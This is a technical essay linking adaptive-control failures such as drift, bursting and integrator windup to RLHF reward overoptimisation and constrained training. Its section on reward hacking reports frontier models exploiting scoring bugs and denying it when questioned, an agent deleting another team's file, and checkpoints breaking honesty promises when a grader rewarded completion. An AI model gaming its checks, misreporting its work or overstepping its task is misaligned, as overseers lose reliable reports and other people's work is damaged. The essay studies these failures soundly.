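over every window of length T. In the example, the integral over ten seconds is 2.4 at the start but only 0.001 from t = 9,999, so no fixed α works. With several parameters, the signals must also vary independently enough to reveal an error in any combination of them. A constant setpoint can determine one parameter and a sine wave two. Åström's *Interactions Between Excitation and Unmodeled Dynamics in Adaptive Control* (1984) gives excitation a major role in failures like those Rohrs found.

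Without it, an adaptive system may run smoothly for a long time and then suddenly perform badly. Suppose the input in the example returns to 1 at t = 9,999. The controller predicts an output of 10, the plant produces 2.1, and the error jumps from 0.025 to −7.9. The large input then corrects the estimate within a few seconds.

In a closed loop this can repeat without any outside change. During quiet running the parameters drift until the loop becomes unstable and the output begins to swing. The swings provide informative data, so the parameters return to good values, the output settles, and the drift starts again. Engineers call this cycle *bursting*. Anderson (1985), in *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena*, showed that it can occur with several widely used estimation algorithms. Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting scenaria in adaptive algorithms*, derived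 a lower bound on how badly a wide class of such algorithms can perform in the worst case when excitation is insufficient.

An engineer can add a probing signal to keep the data varied, but the probe unsettles the plant that the controller is meant to hold steady. The probe must also be slow enough not to excite the unmodelled dynamics and strong enough to outweigh the disturbance. Rohrs and colleagues warned that even a well-excited system may tolerate only extremely small modelling errors. Åström also suggested monitoring the excitation and switching adaptation off when it is poor, on the rule "don't fit a model to bad data". While adaptation is off, the controller cannot follow changes in the plant.

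### Dead zones, projection and leakage

Other remedies change the adaptive rule instead of the input. A *dead zone* stops adaptation whenever the error is smaller than a threshold, which the engineer sets at the largest disturbance expected. In the fading-input example, that threshold is 0.75 in size, and the error never gets large enough to start adaptation, so the estimate stays at 1, half the true value. The engineer has to know a bound on the disturbance and accept any lasting error below it. If the bound is too low, drift can resume.

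*Projection* keeps the estimate within a range that the engineer believes contains the true value. When the estimate reaches the edge, the rule blocks any change that would take it outside but lets it move back in, just as conditional integration does for a saturated controller. With a range from 0 to 5, the estimate in the example reaches 5 after 624 seconds and stays there. The estimate can still drift inside the range, so every value in the range must be safe. If the range leaves out the true value, the estimate can never reach it. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues used a form of projection to prove robustness to unmodelled dynamics for linear plants whose internal states are all measurable.

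Petros Ioannou and Petar Kokotovic proposed *leakage*, which steadily pulls the estimate back towards zero:

dθ̂/dt = γεu − σθ̂.

The engineer does not need to know a bound on the disturbance or the parameter. With σ = 0.1, the estimate in the example peaks at about 1.2 and then falls towards zero. The table compares the three remedies.

| Time | No remedy | Dead zone, 0.75 | Projection, 0 to 5 | Leakage, σ = 0.1 |
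|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 15 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.08 |
| 255 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.19 |
| 9,999 | 10 | 1 | 5 | 0.01 |

All three keep the estimate bounded, but none of them finds the true value of 2, because a fading input doesn't supply the information.

Leakage also biases the estimate when nothing is wrong. Take a steady input of 1 and no disturbance. The estimate comes to rest when

2 − θ̂ = 0.1θ̂,

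which gives 1.82 instead of 2. With an input of 0.1, it rests at 0.18, because the leak now outweighs the evidence. A smaller σ reduces the bias but permits more drift.

The engineer can instead let the estimate leak towards a prior guess, as the KL penalty in RLHF pulls the policy towards its reference. With a guess of 1.9 and an input of 1, the estimate settles at 1.99. The bias is small if the guess is good, and the estimate stays near the guess when the data are poor.

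In Rohrs's simulation with a constant disturbance, a leak of σ = 0.01 would stop the feedback strength at about 5.8, well below the unstable value of 17. But the same leak causes trouble in a plant that needs strong feedback to stay stable. Take dy/dt = y + u with an actuator that has no limits, and let u = −ky. The loop is stable only if k exceeds 1. The rule dk/dt = y² raises k until y goes to zero, and k then stays where it is. With leakage the rule becomes

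dk/dt = y² − σk.

With the leak, k falls whenever y is small. Once k drops below 1, y grows again and pushes k back up. These bursts gradually die away, leaving y at a constant size of √σ, or 0.1 for σ = 0.01. The error persists because the leak keeps removing the gain that stabilises the plant, and only a nonzero error can replace that gain.

Later versions of leakage reduce this bias. One applies the leak only when the estimate exceeds a chosen size, which removes the bias for smaller values but again requires a bound on the parameter. Another makes the leak proportional to the size of the error, so it vanishes when the error does. This can remove the bias when there is no disturbance, but a strong leak can still stop the estimate before it reaches the true value. With σ = 1 and a steady input of 1, an estimate that starts at zero stops at 1 when the true value is 2.

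## Optimising a fixed learned reward, 2017 to 2026

In Rohrs's last simulation, the measured error shrank for hundreds of seconds while the controller moved towards instability. In the 1970s, central banks that tried to control the money supply also found that a measure could stay on target while the outcome they cared about did not.

### Goodhart's law

At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975, Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, remarked that a statistical relationship "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". For example, suppose a central bank notices that bank deposits rise and fall with spending, and limits deposits in order to limit spending. Banks and their customers can then devise substitutes for deposits, so deposits stay on target but spending does not.

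In a later account, reposted as *goodharts law* (2018), Goodhart called this a humorous throwaway line, but he had evidence for it. The oil shock and inflation of 1973–74 had disturbed many monetary relationships, and the ones policymakers had chosen as targets seemed to break down most.

A reward model also relies on a statistical relationship, between the features of a text and labellers' choices. Training a policy against the reward model can break that relationship even if nobody evades a rule, because it moves the policy's outputs away from the texts that people compared.

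### Gold and proxy rewards

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this failure at OpenAI. Human labels would have cost too much for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and called its score the *gold reward*. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, always marking the output with the higher gold reward as the better one. They held back a tenth of these comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and checked the results against the gold reward.

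They used both reinforcement learning with no KL penalty and *best-of-n sampling*, which draws n answers from the policy and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Best-of-n leaves the policy's weights unchanged but changes the distribution of answers. The KL divergence of this distribution from the original policy is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 nats for n = 10 and 10 nats for n = 60,000.

One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With n = 10, the proxy picked "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, it picked a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With n = 30,000, it picked a definition of a pothole with a gold score of 0.55, so the gold score for a single question does not change steadily as n increases.

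Averaged over many prompts, the gold reward rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold reward over the initial policy was

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n,
R(d) = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α and β are fitted coefficients, and this β is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient of earlier sections. The square root is a natural measure of distance because KL divergence grows with the square of a small change. Moving a 50/50 policy to 60/40 gives a KL divergence of 0.020 nats, and moving it twice as far, to 70/30, gives 0.082.

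Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. They did not test the reinforcement learning formula this way. That formula also cannot hold very close to the start of training, where its slope becomes infinite.

### The peak and the return to zero

The slope of the reinforcement learning curve is

dR/dd = α − β ln d − β,

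which is positive for small d and negative for large d. It is zero when ln d = α/β − 1, so the gold reward peaks at

d* = e^(α/β − 1).

At that point the bracket α − β ln d equals β, so the peak height is βd*. The gain returns to zero when ln d = α/β, or d = e × d*, which is about 2.7 times the distance of the peak.

Writing x for d/d* simplifies the law to

R(d)/R(d*) = x(1 − ln x),

so the curve has the same shape whatever the coefficients are.

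| Distance d, relative to the peak | KL divergence, relative to the peak | Gain in gold reward, relative to the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 85% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 4 | 61% |
| 2.72 | 7.39 | 0% |
| 4 | 16 | −155% |

Stopping at half the best distance loses 15% of the possible gain, while going to twice the best distance loses 39%. A developer who is unsure of the best distance should therefore stop early.

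Larger proxy reward models had nearly the same α but a smaller β. The peak's position depends exponentially on α/β, so a small reduction in β moves the peak a long way. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak comes at 20 nats with a gain of 1.8. Reducing β to 0.3 moves the peak to 106 nats and raises the gain to 3.1.

More comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance, whatever their size. Policy size mattered less, though Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started out better and gained less from optimisation, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

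The gold model was itself a reward model with the same architecture as the proxies, so the gold model and the proxies may have shared errors that the experiment could not reveal. Human judgment can also be wrong about what people want. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues used human feedback to train a robotic hand, which learned to look as if it was grasping a ball when it was not. In an experiment that treats human labels as the truth, this would count as success.

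### Noise and extrapolation

Random error in the proxy cannot by itself explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that the expected gain in gold reward is then the proxy gain multiplied by

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)).

A Kalman filter weights each new measurement by the same fraction. With variances of 16 and 9, the fraction is 16/(16 + 9) = 0.64, so a proxy gain of 5 implies an expected gold gain of 3.2. The expected gold reward rises by less than the proxy, but it still rises whenever the proxy does.

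The gold reward can fall only if the proxy is systematically wrong somewhere. For example, if longer answers are always better in the comparisons, the reward model learns to reward length. The policy then writes answers longer than any the labellers saw, where extra length no longer helps. Gao and colleagues expected failures of this kind, outside the reward model's training data, to be the main source of the β term, but they based this on their reading of the curves and did not measure it separately.

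### How far this resembles drift

In the runs without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so the distance d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. With random, independent updates, d would typically have grown only with the square root of the number of steps, as the error from random noise does in a navigator. The faster growth suggests that successive updates pushed in much the same direction. The closest navigation analogy is a gyroscope with a constant drift rate, which produces a position error that grows on average in proportion to time.

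Combined with the overoptimisation law, this suggests that a policy whose gold reward peaks at step 1,000 will fall back to its original quality at around step 2,700.

As with drift, nothing outside the loop corrects the policy, and short runs don't reliably predict what happens in long ones. But the policy's early changes are improvements, whereas a navigator's position error is a fault from the start. The policy also stops changing when training ends, while a navigator keeps drifting as long as it runs.

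The causes differ too. A navigator gets lost because small errors add up, whereas the policy gets worse because it has entered a region where the reward model is wrong. The same distance in another direction might have done no harm. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar gain, and advised against using KL to compare different methods. If the reward model had been accurate everywhere, the same steady movement would have improved the policy.

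### The KL penalty as leakage

The KL penalty matches a remedy for drift in adaptive controllers almost exactly. Return to the policy with two possible answers, A and B. Let z be the logarithm of the odds of A, z₀ the reference policy's value of z, Δ the reward model's score for A minus its score for B, and w the weight of the KL penalty. Following the gradient of the penalised objective gives

dz/dt = π(A)π(B) × (Δ − w(z − z₀)).

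The reward pushes z away from the reference, and the penalty pulls it back in proportion to the distance. This is leakage towards a prior guess, with an extra factor that slows all movement when one answer dominates. The policy comes to rest at

z = z₀ + Δ/w.

With z₀ = 0, Δ = 1 and w = 0.455, z is 2.2, which gives the 9-to-1 policy from the earlier example. With w = 0, z has no resting point, and the odds of A grow as long as training continues.

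The leak protects a policy less well than it protects an adaptive controller. When the data are uninformative, the controller's correction fades and the leak takes over. The policy is instead pushed by the score gap Δ, and nothing keeps that gap small for outputs unlike the ones people compared. A reward model may give its highest scores to outputs for which it has the least evidence.

When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, the gold reward depended only on the KL divergence the policy had reached. A stronger penalty made the policy settle earlier on the same curve, so it had the same effect as stopping the run early. It also raised the proxy reward at a given divergence, but without a measurable gain in gold reward. They warned that this result might be sensitive to the training settings.

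Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) later found, in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that the penalty improved results beyond what early stopping achieved alone. They trained language models to follow instructions and used early stopping in every run. For a model with 3 billion parameters, outputs beat the reference answers 44.2% of the time without a penalty and 52.8% with one. GPT-4.1 Nano provided both the preference labels and the final verdicts, so the comparison is weak evidence of how human judges would rate the outputs.

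### Training without a separate reward model

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) removes the reward model. Rearranging the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives the reward as r = w × ln(π/ρ), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. DPO substitutes this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and fits the policy directly to people's choices.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two similar methods, IPO and SLiC, on summarising Reddit posts. They used three model sizes and seven penalty weights, with GPT-4 as the judge. Quality again rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With weak penalties, the best results often came after training on only a quarter of the data.

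Gao and colleagues' formula also fitted these results, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, the shape found for best-of-n, fitted about as well as the formula, so the hump is better established than the formula's logarithm.

Model size had a stronger effect here. The policy with 1 billion parameters deteriorated almost at once, while the one with 6.9 billion deteriorated less, and little or not at all under IPO. This need not contradict the weak effect of policy size in the earlier study, because in DPO the policy also serves as its own reward model, so a larger policy means a larger reward model. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), which reviews both results, also cites evidence that more capable agents often exploit a misspecified reward more, so greater size does not reliably make training safer.

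### How much data supports how much training

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a policy should move given M comparisons. In their model, the gold rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which a share p suits any given prompt. The policy knows nothing about the rest, so at best it can pick the best of the suitable answers that it has data on. The best of N normal draws lies at most about σ√(2 ln N) above the average. A KL budget of K separately limits the gain to σ√(2K). Together,

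gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

With p = 1, increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises the data limit by 37%, from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. At 300,000 comparisons, increasing the KL budget beyond about 13 nats cannot raise the limit any further.

They tested the data limit with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxy models of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, the peak gold reward followed the square root of ln M (R² = 0.992) only slightly more closely than ln M (0.990), but much more closely than M (0.571). The experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy rather than training a new one, so the exact budget may not transfer to reinforcement learning.

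### Moving the reference

A fixed reference can limit useful learning as well as harmful change. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report from NVIDIA, describes prolonged training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, code and puzzles. As the policy moved away from the reference, the KL term came to dominate the objective and the updates shrank. The researchers therefore replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy and reset the optimiser's state whenever validation scores fell or stopped improving.

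In the two-answer example, each such reset lets z move another Δ/w, so the odds of A settle at 9 to 1, then 81 to 1, then 729 to 1. Ackermann and colleagues showed that, in general, k rounds have the same optimal policy as a single round with the penalty weight divided by k. Each round is a leaky integrator and settles, but the movements add up across rounds, so the whole sequence behaves like an integrator without a leak and nothing bounds the total movement. NVIDIA's researchers used an outside measurement, scores on held-out problems, to decide when to intervene.

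After the first reset, validation scores improved again with all other settings unchanged. Several later resets coincided with changes to the data, the reward or the length of the answers, so the model's large overall gains do not measure how much the resets contributed.

Ackermann and colleagues isolated the effect better. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts and judged the results with a separate gold reward model.

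| Policy | Win rate, fixed reference | Win rate, with resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

For the smallest Pythia model, no fixed penalty weight matched the resets, even though in theory a weaker penalty leads to the same optimum. The path that training takes must therefore also affect the result. Late in each round, the gradient shrank and the reward model became more accurate about the policy's current outputs. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the improved accuracy to flatness, because a sharp peak, where a small change in the output changes the score a lot, is more likely to be an error in the reward model. They then penalised the size of the gradient directly, with no KL penalty, and raised the win rate in the instruction-following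 test from 52.8% to 59.2%. The method would not help with a reward model that is wrong over a broad, flat region.

*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) proposes a compromise that penalises distance from both the initial policy and the current one. In control terms, the pull towards the initial policy is leakage. The pull towards the current policy is more like drag, because it slows each step but doesn't draw the policy back to a fixed point.

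### Rewards that a program checks

Developers of reasoning models now often replace the learned reward with an automatic check. A program compares the final answer with a known solution or runs the model's code against tests. This method is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). *Scaling Up RL* recommends it because it avoids the weaknesses of learned reward models.

The advantage depends on what checks the answers. Ackermann and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems, which it initially answered correctly 37.5% of the time. In some runs a rule checked each answer, and in others a small language model that was given the correct answer scored it from 1 to 5.

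| Restraint on the policy | Accuracy, rule-based check | Accuracy, language model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 75.7% | 67.8% |

Without the KL penalty, training against the judge almost destroyed the model's ability to solve the problems. In a similar run, a smaller model learned to fill its answers with brackets and invented formatting tags that earned high scores. When the reward came from the rule-based check, the penalty did not help, and it cut the smaller model's accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2%. This is consistent with the training of GLM-4.5 and Olmo, which dropped the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards.

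A program can also accept wrong answers, for instance when its tests miss a case. Suppose a policy gives correct answers 20% of the time, wrong answers that pass the check 60% of the time, and wrong answers that fail it 20% of the time. Both kinds of passing answer earn a reward of 1. The ordinary policy gradient changes each answer's score in proportion to its probability times its reward above the average, here 0.8:

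correct: 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04
wrong but accepted: 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12
rejected: 0.2 × (−0.8) = −0.16.

The accepted wrong answers gain three times as much as the correct ones. Once the probabilities again sum to one, the share of correct answers has fallen slightly and the average reward has risen. If 60% of the answers had initially been correct and 20% wrong but accepted, the same update would have favoured the correct answers.

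In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) derive general conditions under which reward rises while correctness falls under a fixed verifier. They also prove that the data available during training are in general not enough to detect the wrong answers the verifier accepts. Detecting them requires a second measurement, as it does with the faulty thermometer under integral action. They propose auditing some of the answers for correctness and using the results to correct the update. In their experiments, partial auditing reduced accepted errors and increased correct answers.

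*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) confirms the danger in a setting where each output has an exact reward that covers both the decision and the reasons for it. The researchers trained some policies on the exact verifier and others on deliberately degraded ones. In every replication, training on one overly lenient verifier led to a lower final true reward than training on the exact one, and the difference was significant in most. A lenient verifier with a different flaw lowered the true reward even more.

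### Reward hacking in current models

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Training can only reinforce an exploit that the policy sometimes finds. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, smaller open models learned to exploit flawed code tests very slowly, if at all, unless the researchers told them to look for exploits.

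Frontier models find flaws in their scoring more readily than earlier models did. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) describes models from several developers that exploited bugs in scoring code, although the same models disavowed doing so when asked. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported tests of five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. According to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026), all five cheated, and most did not admit it when questioned.

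Rates of cheating now differ greatly between models. The security company Gray Swan tests agents in 25 scenarios, running each variant five times. In one, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon has a rate of 8.0% in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The low rates show that training on rewards does not inevitably produce frequent cheating, though the models that rarely cheated might behave differently in situations unlike the tests.

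That gap matters because some models reason about the grader. In 2022 Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that their scaling laws might break down once models could. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this ability in checkpoints from an OpenAI o3 training run that had no safety training. They fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. They then gave each copy a task it could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest.

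| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The effect of the grader's supposed preference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late checkpoint was also more honest than the earlier one when the documents described a grader that rewarded honesty, so a test with such a grader would have ranked it as the safer model.

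## Penalty weights that act as integrators, 2019 to 2026

A policy trained with a fixed KL penalty weight settles at a divergence the developer cannot predict. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same weight but different random seeds sometimes ended at very different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust the weight during training. Such controllers add up past errors, so the mathematics of integral action and the warning about windup both apply to them directly.

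### A Lagrange multiplier is a running sum

Suppose a developer wants the highest reward for which some cost C stays at or below a limit d. The Lagrangian method turns the limit into a penalty. The policy trains to maximise

reward − λ(C − d),

while the multiplier λ follows the rule

λ ← max(0, λ + K(C − d)).

The penalty weight λ rises while the cost exceeds the limit and falls while the cost is below it. As long as λ stays above zero, its value after any number of updates is its starting value plus K times the sum of all past violations. That sum is the integral I from the heated room, and K is the gain. The limit d is the setpoint, and the policy in training is the plant. The sign is reversed from the heated room because a larger λ lowers the cost, as a larger command to an air conditioner lowers the temperature.

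Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, pointed out that the update rule for the penalty weight λ is integral control, and used this to redesign the rule. The proof that integral control removes steady-state error also holds here whenever training settles with λ above zero. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes the same update as standard in constrained RLHF, where the limits apply to scores for qualities such as safety.

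### The adaptive KL weight

With w as the weight of the KL penalty, Ziegler and colleagues used the rule

e = (KL − target)/target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2;
w ← w × (1 + 0.1e).

Ziegler and colleagues called this a "log-space proportional controller" because the change in the weight is proportional to the error. But when the error sets how fast a control moves, as with Minorsky's rudder, the control is an integral of the error. Here ln w changes by about 0.1e at each update, so ln w is a running sum of past errors. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, note that the weight changes like a Lagrange multiplier for a constraint that limits divergence to the target. Each step has the same direction, although Ziegler's rule also scales the step by w and limits its size.

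The rule can wind up. In the two-answer example from earlier sections, a weight of 0.455 gives odds of 9 to 1 for answer A and a divergence of 0.368 nats, and no policy can exceed 0.693 nats. Suppose the developer sets a target of 1 nat. The error stays at its lower limit of −0.2, so each update cuts the weight by 2%. After 200 updates the weight is

0.455 × 0.98²⁰⁰ = 0.455/57 = 0.008.

Most of these cuts have no effect because the system is saturated: the policy already answers A almost every time, and the penalty weight cannot go below zero. If the developer now corrects the target to 0.368, the weight must climb back to 0.455, a 57-fold increase. It can rise by only 2% per update, so the climb takes 204 updates at the maximum rate. Even if the policy settles at its optimum after every change of weight, the divergence stays more than 20% above the target for about 196 updates.

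A milder form of this can also occur when the target is reachable. Every run starts with a divergence of zero, so the weight falls from the first update until the divergence reaches the target. Ziegler's runs for text style used two million outputs in batches of 1,024, or about 1,950 batches. If the weight changes once per batch, 200 updates of decline and 204 of recovery take up about a fifth of the run. In OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), human ratings were best with a KL weight of about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor with weights of 0 and 2. A 57-fold error would reduce a weight of 0.02 to 0.00035, which is close to no penalty.

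Limiting the error to ±0.2 slows windup but does not prevent it. Without the limit, a divergence of zero would cut the weight by 10% per update. The limit also slows recovery, because even a divergence ten times the target raises the weight by only 2% per update.

Setting a floor on the weight works better. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) describes a PID controller that holds the KL divergence near 0.15. The weight starts at 0.05 and cannot fall below that value, which keeps it from collapsing when the divergence temporarily drops below the target. In a typical run with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the divergence stayed close to its setpoint. In the two-answer example, a floor at a tenth of the starting weight would stop the decline after 114 updates. Recovery would then take about 116 updates at the maximum rate, however long the target had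 been out of reach. If a controller stores its running sum separately from the weight, the floor must also apply to the sum, or the sum will keep falling after the weight reaches its floor.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) reports a run in which a late correction may have done harm. The run used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, with an adaptive KL weight that began at 0.05. The reward rose, then began to fall midway through training. The paper attributes this to the policy having moved so far from the original model that the penalty dominated the reward. Either windup or ordinary overshoot by an integral controller that never saturated would produce this pattern.

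The method remains in common use. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) calls a controller that steers towards a target KL "standard", though its own controller adjusts the weight based on the sign of the average reward in each batch.

### Why pure integration oscillates

Let c be the amount by which the cost exceeds its limit, and suppose that learning for reward pushes the cost up at a constant rate p while the penalty pushes it down:

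dc/dt = p − λ, dλ/dt = Kc.

Starting with c and λ at zero, the solution is

c = (p/√K) sin(√K t), λ = p(1 − cos(√K t)).

A weight of p holds the cost steady. The weight reaches p when the cost is at its highest, but it keeps rising as long as the cost exceeds its limit. By the time the cost is back at the limit, the weight is 2p, so the cost keeps falling well below the limit. The weight lags a quarter of a cycle behind the cost, and the oscillation never dies away. With p = 1 and K = 0.01, the excess peaks at 10 and each cycle lasts 63 updates.

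Stooke and colleagues added a term proportional to the current violation, so that the total penalty is λ + K_P c. The equations then combine into

c″ + K_P c′ + Kc = 0,

where the middle term acts as drag. With K_P = 0.2, the excess peaks at 3.7 and returns to zero without oscillating. A third term, which responds to increases in the cost, can act before the cost reaches its limit.

They tested these rules in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots move towards goals while avoiding hazards. Each contact with a hazard adds to the cost. With the ordinary multiplier, the cost in most environments either oscillated, or overshot and settled slowly. In one task for a four-legged robot with twelve joints, the proportional term damped the oscillations at all four cost limits they tried, and the robot still earned a good reward.

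Stooke and colleagues then varied the integral gain over several orders of magnitude in four environments, with four runs per setting. Adding the proportional term reduced the total violation for gains below 0.1. A high integral gain could also suppress the oscillations by itself. The formula for c predicts this, because the peak and length of the cycle both shrink as K grows. But the high gain also made the penalty swing between its extremes and lowered the reward. The combined controller gave high reward at constraint costs that the ordinary multiplier could not match, the best result on the benchmark at the time. In a further test, the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot.

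The right gains depend on the scale of the reward. Multiplying every reward by ten makes the correct λ ten times larger, so a controller with the old gains takes much longer to reach it. Stooke and colleagues corrected for this by rescaling the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient. Learning curves were then nearly the same across a hundredfold range of reward scales.

### Keeping the sum within bounds

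A negative multiplier would reward violations, so the usual rule keeps λ from falling below zero. Stooke's PID version applies the same lower bound to the integral itself, which is a form of conditional integration. Suppose the cost limit is 25 and the cost stays at 5 for 100 updates. An unbounded sum would reach −2,000. If the cost then jumped to 45, the sum would take another 100 updates to return to zero before it could add any penalty. With the lower bound, the penalty begins at the first violation.

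Stooke's algorithm sets no upper limit on the integral, but the penalty's effect is bounded. The algorithm divides the whole objective by 1 + λ to keep the policy's steps from becoming too large, so the penalty's share of each step is λ/(1 + λ). This is 99% at λ = 99 and 99.9% at λ = 999. If the robot cannot meet its cost limit, λ can climb from 99 to 999 with almost no effect on training, and must later fall by 900 before the penalty's share is back to 99%. A cap on λ prevents this, but if the cap is too low, the penalty may be too weak to enforce a limit that the robot could have met.

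A leaky sum is another possible remedy:

λ ← (1 − ρ)λ + K(C − d).

Letting the penalty weight λ decay has the same drawback as leakage in an adaptive controller: the cost C settles above its limit d. At equilibrium, K(C − d) must equal ρλ, so the cost exceeds the limit by ρλ/K. With ρ = 0.001, K = 0.01 and a required λ of 5, the excess is 0.5.

### Multipliers that stay high in RLHF

Moskovitz and colleagues used multipliers to hold reward scores at chosen targets while training a dialogue model. To keep the multipliers stable, the researchers passed them through a squashing function, a smooth curve that confines any number to a fixed range. They used the sigmoid for a range from 0 to 1 and the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) for −1 to 1. The squashed multipliers could be "overly sticky", staying high for too long after the policy had met its constraints and low for too long when it had not. The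 researchers reduced this by using little or no momentum, the part of an optimiser that carries past updates forward.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) had the same problem when they reimplemented the method as a baseline for *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. Their large batches left few training steps, and with tanh the multipliers stayed high for too long after the policy had satisfied the constraints. They replaced tanh with clipping between −1 and 1.

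To see why this helps, suppose a constraint is violated by 1 unit for 1,000 updates and then oversatisfied by 1 unit, with a learning rate of 0.01. The gradient through tanh includes the curve's slope, which is close to zero at the ends, so a multiplier close to 1 barely responds.

| How the multiplier stays between −1 and 1 | Value after 1,000 updates | Further updates to fall to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
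| tanh | 0.97 | about 940 |
| Clipping only the output | 1 | 950 |
| Clipping the stored value | 1 | 50 |

Clipping the output alone leaves the stored sum free to grow to 10, which is ordinary windup. Clipping the stored value is conditional integration.

These are the clearest signs of windup in RLHF, but both come from implementation notes, which show that the problem occurs but don't measure how much it reduces quality. Clipping also didn't make the method fully stable. In Dai's experiments, response lengths varied more unpredictably under the constrained method than under any other method tested.

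### Alternatives to the plain multiplier

Moskovitz and colleagues point out another weakness, which is that the usual guarantees cover only the average of all the policies and multipliers in a run. In the oscillating example above, the average excess over a full cycle is zero, but the final policy can be anywhere in the cycle, and developers normally deploy the final policy. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* addresses this with "optimistic" updates, for which it proves that the last policy converges. In their common form, optimistic updates add the latest change in the violation v to the usual step:

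λ ← λ + Kv + K(v − previous v).

Over many updates, the extra changes add up to K times the current violation, plus a constant. This form of optimism is therefore proportional-integral control with equal gains, and it damps the oscillation as Stooke's proportional term does.

Removing the lag in the plant also works. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) uses a formula for the best policy at each value of λ, so the policy responds immediately. Finding the multiplier is then a convex problem, so small enough steps converge without circling the solution. In an experiment with two candidate answers per prompt, the original policy fell 0.2394 short of the required helpfulness score. After 1,000 updates, the shortfall was 0.0006 on the training data and zero on the test data, and the safety score had also improved. Learned reward models supplied both scores, so these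 figures measure how well the controller met its setpoint, not whether people would find the answers helpful.

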